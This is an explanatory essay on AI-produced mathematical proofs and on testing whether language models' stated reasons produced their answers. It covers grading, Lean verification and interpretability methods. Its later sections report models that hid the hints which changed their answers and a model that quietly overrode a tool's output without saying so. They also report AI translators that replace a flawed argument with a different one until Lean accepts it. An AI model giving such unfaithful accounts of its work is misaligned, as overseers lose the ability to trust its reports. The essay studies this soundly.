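Human examiners usually work from an official solution and a marking scheme, which lists the points for each part of a proof. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether these also help models grade proofs. They took correct solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the score by a known number of points. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

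On the scale used to measure agreement, 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A difference of four points counts 16 times as much as a difference of one. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. When given the official solution and marking scheme, none of the 14 models reached 0.70, a level sometimes treated as acceptable for automated marking in schools. Without them, the best result was 0.53, because the model also had to work out the solution.

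The extra material helped on average, but some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed better with the experts without it. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often could not follow the official solution and made things up. A marking scheme adds work because the grader has to understand two arguments and match their parts. A weak grader might also give a point for "uses the base-2n representation" just because the phrase appears, even if the calculation after it is wrong.

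Ospanov and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into two steps. A model first writes a case for each possible mark from 0 to 7. The same model then repeatedly scores how fair these cases are, mostly those for the marks that look most promising. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement to 0.63, compared with at most 0.50 for the other methods they tried. The method needs an official solution, so it can't help with a question that nobody has answered.

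### What a grader's approval is worth

Suppose a model gives 100 correct answers, 60 with sound arguments and 40 with flawed ones. A grader that accepts 95 percent of sound arguments and 20 percent of flawed ones will accept 57 sound arguments and 8 flawed ones. The share of flawed arguments falls from 40 percent before grading to about 12 percent (8 of 65) among those accepted.

If the grader instead accepted 38 percent of flawed arguments, as GPT-5.2 Pro did on the university problems, it would accept about 15 of them, and 21 percent of the accepted arguments would be flawed.

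Running the same grader again may not help much. If its mistakes were independent, requiring two approvals would leave about 54 sound arguments and fewer than 2 flawed ones. But a grader that misreads a step once may misread it again, and will do so if its verdicts are consistent. Graders that check for different faults are more likely to catch each other's errors, which is why Naik and colleagues combined several prompts.

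An imperfect grader also distorts the measured flawed share. The first grader above rejects 35 of the 100 arguments, so it would report a flawed share of 35 percent instead of 40. A grader that accepted 75 percent of flawed arguments would report only 13 percent. Researchers can correct for this if people grade a sample first, to find how often the model accepts sound arguments (a) and flawed ones (b). If it accepts a share r of all arguments, then

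sound share = (r − b) / (a − b).

For the first grader, this gives (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60, which is correct. The sample has to resemble the arguments the grader will later judge. Gonzalez and colleagues found that several models graded combinatorics proofs too generously and complex analysis proofs too harshly, so a correction based on one subject could make the estimate worse in another.

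## Judging whether a machine-checked proof explains its result

People and language models miss errors when they grade written arguments, but a program that checks formal proofs doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of a step. In 2026, AI systems settled two of the most famous open problems in mathematics with proofs in Lean.

In September, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow an initially smooth fluid to develop a singularity in a finite time. A singularity is a point where the fluid's speed grows without limit. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the result. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company posted a paper and a Lean version of the proof, which took another 17 hours to write and verify.

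On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a short note (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof exists only as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A day later, the Lean community's blog expressed "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

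Both theorems are therefore true. A reader who also wants to know why has to check whether the formal proof is valid, whether the formal statement matches the intended one, and whether any readable account matches the formal proof.

### Is the formal proof valid?

新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how people checked the Riemann proof using a list of questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the proof appeared. Rebuilding the proof takes about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space. Dozens of people rebuilt it, and their exported proof files were identical.

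Several independently written kernels then checked the exported file. One of them, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes. Lean's official kernel has had bugs that could let an invalid proof through, so checking with several kernels means that an invalid proof would have to exploit a bug in every one of them.

Nobody can read the proof's 17 million lines, so it is not transferable in Easwaran's sense. But a recipient doesn't have to trust Alpöge, because a formal proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. By contrast, the strength of a record of Miller–Rabin passes as evidence depends on how the sender chose the bases.

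### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A valid formal proof can prove the wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Klowden and Tao (2026) point out in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that an AI system could mistakenly allow zero and then produce a certified proof that the theorem is false. The proof would be very short, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

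A definition can also refer to something that doesn't exist. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which n is the smallest whole number that is not the sum of two whole numbers, and r is 1/(n + 1). There is no such n, because every whole number is the sum of itself and 0. But Lean's command for finding the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. In Lean, n is therefore 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

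Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can detect every hidden problem of this kind, even one that could decide whether any given program ever stops. This rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but it doesn't show that translators must often fail on ordinary mathematics.

In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. Other AI systems did most of the accuracy checking. Meta counted 56 percent of the target statements in one book as formalised, but a Lean user who went through those statements could not find one without a fatal error.

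The Riemann proof avoids this problem because its statement was already in mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had examined it before the proof existed. 新智元 reports that Lean users also restated the hypothesis in a separate file that imports only mathlib. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement, so nobody could have made a false proof pass by changing a definition or adding an axiom in the 17 million lines.

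People can also take a formal result to mean more than it does. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four statements, labelled A to D, and proving any one of them solves it. OpenAI proved C and D, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. The proof doesn't settle whether the equations can break down without such a force.

### A wrong argument with a valid translation

Most readers will look for an explanation in the written account, but a valid formal proof doesn't show that this account is right. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof was

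p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0, since neither factor is negative.

The factorisation is wrong. At x = 0 it gives −1, but p(0) is 1. The reasoning after it is wrong too, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

Bastounis and colleagues asked for this argument in Lean, in a form that Lean would accept. ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation,

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

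A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1, so the theorem follows. Anyone who heard only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

A translation can also replace one correct argument with another. Bastounis and colleagues' second example concerns a symmetric matrix A, a square table of numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped. The claim is that the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof shows that this sum equals the sum of the squares of A's eigenvalues. ChatGPT's Lean proof shows instead that it equals the sum of the squares of A's entries, so Lean checked only this second argument. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), the eigenvalues are 2 + √5 and 2 − √5, and both methods give 18.

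These changes happen because the system revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and nothing in this process rewards keeping the original reasoning. If the original is wrong, the system can only succeed by finding a different proof. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to check that translation.

### Four derivatives or five

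Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One is in a lemma about functions that repeat in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. Let F be such a function with an average of zero, and let G be the function with an average of zero whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r. The two versions of the lemma are:

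- OpenAI's paper: ‖G‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- the Lean code: ‖G‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that may depend on m. The paper bounds G using four more derivatives of F than of G, and the Lean code needs five. The Lean result is weaker, so it doesn't establish the paper's bound.

The written argument for four extra derivatives breaks F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If F has m + 4 derivatives, the size of wave k is at most of order 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴. Going from F to G can magnify the wave by a factor of order 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can magnify it by a further |k|ᵐ, which leaves a size of at most order 1/(1 + |k|)³. The number of pairs k at a distance of about r from zero is proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. With only three extra derivatives, it would behave like the sum of 1/r, which is infinite. The Lean proof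 needs a fifth extra derivative because it reuses a general result that requires the waves to shrink one power faster than necessary.

The paper's bound therefore looks right, although Lean has not checked it. The theorem doesn't depend on it, since the Lean proof reaches the same conclusion with five. The paper and the Lean version also differ on a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version contains an extra quantity and has a substantially different proof, and neither version follows easily from the other.

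Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code can't show that OpenAI's written proof is correct, so the paper needs the same review as any other. They take no position on whether the proof is correct. One could fairly defend the theorem by noting that OpenAI described the code as formalising the paper's "results", and that it does prove the main ones. That defence is less useful to a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the theorem holds, or who wants to use the four-derivative bound elsewhere.

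Finding such mismatches may be getting easier. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare the two versions of the lemma, it found the extra derivative in less than four minutes. They still had to confirm this by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

### What human reviewers found

OpenAI had announced ten other results on 1 August, again with a written account and Lean proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of these results, collected by 27 August. No confirmed error in a main result remained. However, the assessments varied in depth, and three of the ten results had only one assessment each.

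A human reader can judge whether a written argument is clear enough to follow, even when a formal proof of the result exists. One reviewer of a proof about the volume of convex shapes asked for major revisions because the written steps were too compressed to verify independently. The reviewer had no counterexample, and the main result had already been formally proved.

In the other case, the reviewer was wrong to report an apparent error in a proof about repeated quantum games. The manuscript's formula had a bar over one symbol, which made it refer to the probability of failure. Software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer's early assessment criticised a formula about the probability of success. The reviewer withdrew the objection in the revised assessment.

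Later work supports some of the results in a different way. OpenAI had shown that a certain problem about finding the nearest point in a grid is hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1/400). Another researcher then proved that it is hard even for factors close to n^(1/8), which implies the earlier result if both use the same definitions. Other mathematicians used the mechanism of OpenAI's proof about non-sofic groups, a kind of algebraic object, to construct new examples. This kind of reuse is good evidence that someone has learned something from a proof, because knowing only that the theorem is true isn't enough to adapt its proof.

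### Measuring intermediate claims

Formal proofs also let researchers measure how an argument is organised. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Safal Aryal measured this for 96 projects chosen at random from the 524 in OpenAI's library. Aryal compared them with mathlib, which human contributors wrote and reviewed over several years, and with two research projects by humans.

The measurements concern cuts. Removing one means replacing every use of the intermediate claim with a copy of its proof. If the proof uses the claim only once, naming it saves nothing and adds a little length. If the claim's proof has s steps and the author uses it u times, stating it separately makes the whole proof shorter when

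(u − 1) × s > u + 1.

A claim with a ten-step proof that is used three times saves 20 steps and costs 4.

Aryal also looked for repeated pieces that the proof's author had never named. The available compression is how much shorter a proof could become by proving repeated pieces once and reusing them, wherever that saves space. The realised share is the fraction of that reduction that the author's own claims can achieve.

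| | mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs with an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% |
| Proofs that are longer with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Available compression realised | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same, in proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

The last row leaves out proofs that call automated commands, such as one that solves arithmetic problems. These commands write long, repetitive passages into a proof, and an author can't name the pieces inside them. Automation therefore accounts for only part of the gap. Mathlib's polish doesn't seem to explain the rest, since the two research projects come close to mathlib in this row, but two projects make a small comparison.

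The difference between 40 and 13 percent is less striking than it looks, because it arises mainly from OpenAI's proofs stating intermediate claims more often. Among proofs that state any, about 85 percent in OpenAI's library and about 76 percent in mathlib are longer than they would be without them. Extra length isn't always a fault. Even in mathlib, 74 percent of intermediate claims are used exactly once, and many of them probably help a reader follow the argument.

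The compression is also small. Reusing repeated pieces could shorten the average proof by roughly 8 percent in OpenAI's library and 3 percent in mathlib. The proofs' own claims can shorten it by about 2 percent in both libraries. OpenAI's proofs contain about as much useful reuse as mathlib's but leave more repetition in place.

The method's main limitation for Dowek's definition is that it counts two pieces of a proof as repeated only if they are identical. Suppose a proof works out 12345679 × 36 and 12345679 × 63 separately, by the same steps. A mathematician would prove once that 12345679 × 9n is the digit n written nine times, then apply this rule to 4 and 7. The method finds nothing to compress, because the two calculations contain different numbers. It therefore can't detect that the proof lacks a general lemma, which Dowek thinks an explanation needs.

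Aryal came closer to this question by measuring how often projects reuse their own separately stated lemmas. In the first 67 OpenAI projects, this reuse seemed to save more than it did in mathlib, but the difference was no longer statistically significant with 94 projects. So the measurements show that AI-written proofs are more repetitive, but not that they explain less.

### Proofs that teach little

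Klowden and Tao describe a quality that a repetition count leaves out, the "smell" by which experienced mathematicians often judge an argument before they check the details. A good proof shows where the main difficulty lies, which steps overcome it and which are routine. This also makes the proof more robust, because a reader who understands the strategy can often fix a wrong sign without starting again.

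Klowden and Tao warn that an AI system trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give little insight into the subject. People usually include motivation and context when they write a proof, but a proof checker tests for neither. Klowden and Tao add that mathematicians who embrace AI uncritically could produce a flood of papers that are correct and new but build no intuition in their authors or readers.

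The Riemann proof partly fits this description. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that the proof still had no complete human explanation. With the four colour theorem, by contrast, mathematicians could follow the overall argument and left only the case checks to a computer. But Alpöge understands some of the strategy behind the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search, which began in an easier setting and moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a vital suggestion near the end.

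### Turning a formal proof into a readable one

People can sometimes recover an explanation from a formal proof. In *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular*, Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) gave the AI system AxiomProver a new theorem about prime numbers, stated in ordinary language. The system produced a formal statement and a proof of about 3,500 lines without human help. Over 1,000 of those lines prove a classical result that a mathematician would just cite.

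The researchers then wrote a readable paper without AI. They report that the Lean proof does not at first resemble the argument in the paper. Lean needs every conversion and special case spelled out, and the system had often taken whichever route the library made easiest. They had to work out the underlying ideas before they could describe them. The Riemann proof is almost 5,000 times as long.

Formalising a proof can also lead to new insight. De Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues (*Banach Lattices and Phase Retrieval*, 2026) found one of their own proofs very hard to put into Lean, so they worked with language models to simplify it. The new proof was more elementary but, they thought, perhaps less illuminating. They published both because the two contained different ideas.

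For simpler theorems, software can help readers explore a proof. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) links each step of a written proof to a Lean version and runs the Lean version on numbers the reader chooses. One example is the theorem that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x above 2. The proof factors x² − 1 into (x − 1)(x + 1). A reader who tries x = 2 gets 3, which is prime, and can see that the theorem needs x to be above 2 because the argument fails when x − 1 is 1.

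In a study with 16 participants, those who used these features answered questions about proofs more correctly and in more detail than those who had the written proof and a chatbot. An instructor also preferred the first group's descriptions of the proofs. The study was small, and the software handles only the kind of proof found in introductory courses. A language model links the text to the Lean code, so the mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues describe could occur here.

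### Scoring proofs for more than correctness

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, compare written proofs of 382 competition problems on five qualities. They measure how concise a proof is, how little it relies on heavy calculation, how simple its ideas are, how many different approaches a model finds, and whether the model can use a requested technique. They compare two models on a problem only when both have solved it correctly, because a wrong proof can easily look elegant.

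To measure conciseness, they ask a language model to shorten each proof as far as possible without changing the argument. Proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro were on average 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions. Most of the five scores were only weakly related to accuracy, so a model that solves more problems doesn't necessarily write proofs that are easier to learn from. Asking for a different style improved the scores for individual proofs but often reduced correctness somewhat.

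The score for avoiding heavy calculation comes closest to Dowek's idea because it penalizes proofs that work through many cases. But none of the scores measures whether a reader understands the result better after reading the proof, and language models do much of the judging.

Another approach is to ask authors to show that they understand their work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains it. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A video is harder to fake than a written introduction, but an author could still memorise a script. Kim's what-if questions would be a better test, but viewers can't ask them during a recorded video.

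### The value of a truth that nobody understands

In September 2026, a declaration initiated by 25 Fields medallists called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could do harm.

But a verified truth has value even without an explanation, as Bastounis and colleagues accept. The users of the 123 software libraries that Claude verified want to know that certain crashes can't happen, and few need to know why. Many mathematical theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". A proof of the hypothesis would remove that condition from all of them, even if nobody understood the proof.

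Primality testing may be an example. Gary Miller's original 1976 test used no random choices, but it relied on a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis. Under that generalisation, every odd composite number n fails the test for some base no larger than 2(ln n)². MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Alpöge's code also proves the hypothesis for a wider family of functions. If that family includes the functions Miller's test needs, then a 1,024-bit number that passes the test for every base up to about a million is certainly prime. Anyone could check a record of those passes without trusting the sender's choice of bases or knowing why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

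## Testing whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, adds 36 and 59 using two parallel computations. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives about 92. The other finds that the last digit is 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The model outputs 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

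When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two computations as before. They attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through whatever weight changes improve its score.

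### A correct method that the model did not use

The answer 95 is correct, and so is the method in the reply. Six plus nine is 15, so we write 5 and carry 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. A reader can check these steps, so the reply justifies the answer, even though it gives a false account of what the model computed.

Watching for mistakes might not expose this. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and so would a model whose rough estimate was 88 instead of 92, because 85 is the closest number to 88 that ends in 5.

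We can define faithfulness as a claim about causes. A stated reason is faithful if:

- changing something it cites changes the answer in the way the reason implies;
- changing something it leaves out does not change the answer.

Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan, and the reason stated in its output is that the applicant has no guarantor. To test that reason, we add a guarantor to the file and run the model again. Then we restore the file, change only the applicant's name, and run it once more. If the new name changes the recommendation, the stated reason was incomplete.

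The first condition needs care when an outcome has two independent causes. Clearing Ben's past default would not have changed his refusal, although the default alone guaranteed it. Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause allows for such cases.

Changing the question does not always show which method the model used, either. If we replace 36 with 37, the answer changes to 96 whether the model carries or not. To tell the two methods apart, we would have to change the carried 1, which means altering the model's internal activity. The first three tests below only require running the model, while the fourth requires access to its internals.

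### Planting a hint

The tester asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version. The hint suggests a wrong answer, and the testers use only questions that the model answers correctly without it, so they don't mistake the model's ordinary errors for effects of the hint. The score is

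answers that switch to the hint and acknowledge its influence / all answers that switch to the hint.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Other models mentioned it even less often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such hints significantly more often than models not trained to reason this way.

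*Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar test on newer reasoning models. It scored the same answers twice, once with Claude Sonnet as the judge and once with an automatic pipeline that searches for text patterns.

| Where the hint appears | Answers that switched | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier reply attributed to the model | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
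| An opinion stated by the user | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Code for grading the answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Information obtained improperly | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Over all five kinds, the acknowledgement rate is 69.7 percent by one method and 82.6 percent by the other. Both are far above the 2025 figures, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the models and the grading differ. Some of the individual rates are much lower than these averages. For example, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged only 16.7 percent of the hints that came from an earlier reply.

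The two methods disagree most on cases involving the user's opinion. One likely reason is that a model can write "the user thinks the answer is B" without stating that this changed its answer. A pattern search may count that sentence as acknowledging the influence, but a stricter judge will not.

Chance can also distort the score. Suppose a model answers 200 four-option questions correctly, but changes 10 percent of its answers when asked again, even without a hint. About 7 of the 200 will then land on the hinted option by chance. If 60 answers switch to the hinted option and 40 of those mention the hint, the score is 67 percent. The hint didn't cause the 7 chance switches, so the model had no influence to report, and leaving them out would raise the score to 75 percent. *CRoS* uses open-ended questions to make chance matches rarer.

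A high score applies only to the influences the testers planted. A model that always acknowledges a user's opinion may still favour whichever option comes first without mentioning it.

### Cutting or editing the written reasoning

If the written reasoning produced the answer, damaging the reasoning should affect the answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by cutting the reasoning off partway and making the model answer at once, or by inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there. They also compared the model's answers with and without any reasoning. The two answers differed more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions.

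In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code-running tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Anyone reading the conversation would have assumed that the number came from the tool.

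Newer models may fail this kind of test more often. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The better a model is at this, the more of its answers will stay the same when someone removes the written reasoning.

If a model keeps its answer after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning, it may have noticed the mistake and worked around it, so the unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored its reasoning. A changed answer can also mislead. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a biased argument, and the model then bases its answer on that argument. Editing the argument will change the answer, so the reasoning passes the test even though it omits the hint that shaped it.

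### Asking the question in reverse

The questions "Is the first river longer than the second?" and "Is the second river longer than the first?" have opposite answers unless the rivers are equally long. If a model answers "yes" to both and supports each answer with an argument about lengths, the lengths cannot explain both answers, but a tendency to say "yes" might. The model may also cite a different length for the same river in each reply.

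Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested thousands of such pairs in 2025 and found contradictory pairs for 13 percent of questions with GPT-4o-mini, 7 percent with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering. All three models are now out of date, but the large differences between them suggest that the problem shrank quickly as models improved.

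Ordinary errors can look like bias here. A model that gets each question right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, will give contradictory answers on 18 percent of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Arcuschin and colleagues therefore asked each question several times and counted a pair only if the model did much worse on one version than the other and the errors matched a bias that also appeared in similar questions.

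Consistent answers are weak evidence that a model's stated reasons produced them. Claude 3.5 Haiku could answer 95 to both 36 + 59 and 59 + 36, and claim both times to have carried the 1, even if it computed the sums another way.

### Changing the model's internal activity

The most direct test alters an intermediate step inside the model. To find such steps, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built a second network that imitates parts of the model using 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced how the features affect one another on a particular input, formed a hypothesis, and tested it by changing the original model's activity.

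In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The tracing suggested that the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to the year before the journal was founded, which ends in 9, gives a year ending in 5. Replacing this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model used the feature to calculate the year, because 9 + 9 is 18, which ends in 8, and few other hypotheses would predict that change.

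Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and that even these successes captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An experiment that confirms one step also doesn't rule out other paths to the answer. In the Dallas example, the model uses a shortcut straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the step through Texas.

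### When an account matches a network

Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, formally defines when an account such as "the model carries the 1" is true of a network.

Let N be the network and H the account, written as a small program with named variables such as "carry". A map τ reads the values of H's variables from the internal state of N. For each permitted change i to the network, let ω(i) be the corresponding change to the account. Then H is a causal abstraction of N if, for every input and every permitted i,

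τ(N after i) = H after ω(i).

In other words, we get the same result whether we alter the network and then translate its state, or translate first and then alter the account.

Researchers usually test this by swapping activity between two runs. Suppose someone claims that a certain group of units holds the carry when a network adds two numbers. The carry is 1 in 36 + 59 and 0 in 31 + 52. We copy the activity of those units from the run on 31 + 52 into the run on 36 + 59. If the claim is right, the network should now answer 85 instead of 95, because the last digit is still 5 but the tens digit is 3 + 5 + 0 = 8. The reverse swap should turn 83 into 93. The claim's score is the share of such swaps for which it correctly predicts the network's output.

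This requirement is stricter than agreement on ordinary inputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also closely match the model's activity at each layer. A stored table of primes and a trial-division program are behaviourally faithful to each other but not explanatorily faithful.

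### Rival accounts of one network

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and proposed that these models represent numbers on a helix and add by rotating along it. For the last digit, we can picture a clock face with ten positions, 36 degrees apart. A 6 sits at 216 degrees and a 9 at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. This doesn't contradict the findings about Claude, because different models can add in different ways.

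It is a bigger problem when two accounts fit the same network. Take a network that reports whether exactly one of two switches is on. Its first unit, p, is 1 if at least one switch is on, and its second, q, is 1 if both are. The network outputs "yes" if p − q is above 0.5. Here are two accounts of it:

- Account A: it checks that at least one switch is on and that they are not both on.
- Account B: it counts the switches that are on, storing the count as p + q, and checks whether the count is 1.

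If we copy both units together from another input, both accounts always predict the output. Their predictions can differ if we copy one unit without the other. Taking q from an input with both switches on, and p from one with both off, gives p = 0 and q = 1. Account A predicts "no", while account B predicts "yes" because the count is 1. The network computes −1 and outputs "no", so account B fails. But no setting of the switches produces p = 0 and q = 1, and a defender of account B could say that testing an impossible state doesn't show how the network normally works.

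In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched small networks of this kind. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and different algorithms that could pass the causal test for the same network. Compact proofs of accuracy have the same weakness.

Denis Sutter and colleagues proved more generally in the same year that if the map τ can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumption is that different inputs leave the network in different internal states. A powerful map can then recover the input from the state, run the algorithm itself and output the result as the network's intermediate value. For example, it could output a carried 1 even if the network never carries. The map can also pair each change to the algorithm's variables with an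 internal state that happens to produce the right output.

Sutter and colleagues showed this using language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. The models couldn't do it, but with a complicated enough map, an algorithm for the task predicted the effect of every swap.

The usual remedy is to restrict the map, for example to linear maps, which can only rotate, stretch and add up activity, and so can do little of the algorithm's computation themselves. But the test then assumes that networks store their intermediate values in a linear form, and a true account could fail because the network stores them some other way. Testing the map on new inputs also helps, because a map that memorised the earlier swaps should fail, although one that computes the algorithm itself would still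 pass.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not always need to be unique, and that it can be enough for it to predict a network's behaviour and help people control it. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct an error, but it does not help someone who asks which reasoning produced an answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model does have a unique underlying explanation, expressed in terms of the structure it learned. Even if they are right, researchers still need a test to identify that explanation.

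### A criterion for explaining a whole model

A swap test examines only the parts of a network that an account mentions. In December 2025 Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, proposed a criterion that leaves no part out. They draw the model as a graph in which each node is an operation and each arrow carries a value to the next one. The model counts as inherently explainable if someone can divide the graph into parts and supply:

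- for every part, a claim about what it does and evidence that the claim is true;
- for every combination of parts, a claim about how they work together, again with evidence;
- a final claim that covers the whole model from input to output.

For example, one part of a model of heart disease might compute 2(age − 50)² + 3. The claim is that risk follows a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at age 50. The evidence is that the slope, 4(age − 50), is zero at 50 and rises with age. Another part might turn blood pressure into a second risk factor. The explanation must also cover how the model combines the two factors, because if they are 2 and 3, adding them gives 5 and multiplying them gives 6.

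Merry and colleagues applied the criterion to PREDICT, a statistical model that doctors in New Zealand use to estimate cardiovascular risk, and concluded that the model is inherently explainable. Under the criterion, importance scores such as SHAP's can be evidence for a claim about what a part of the model does, but they are not explanations by themselves because they contain no such claim.

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it might still be explainable in some other way. It also concerns only the model, not the world, and Merry and colleagues note that a model can be explainable but wrong.

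The weak point of this definition is that it allows any evidence the intended audience considers adequate, from a mathematical derivation to an experiment that removes a part and observes the effect. A derivation settles what a part computes, but an experiment may fit several rival claims, as with the two switches. A regulator who accepted experiments alone could therefore approve two incompatible explanations of the same model. Also, nobody could write a claim by hand for every part of a language model with billions of weights.

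### Translating internal activity into text

Some researchers now train language models to do the describing. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation, the list of numbers inside the network at one point in the text, and describes it in words. The second receives only the words and tries to rebuild the numbers. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains the reason for the second copy: nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. Training instead rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, using the score

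1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error from always guessing the average activation).

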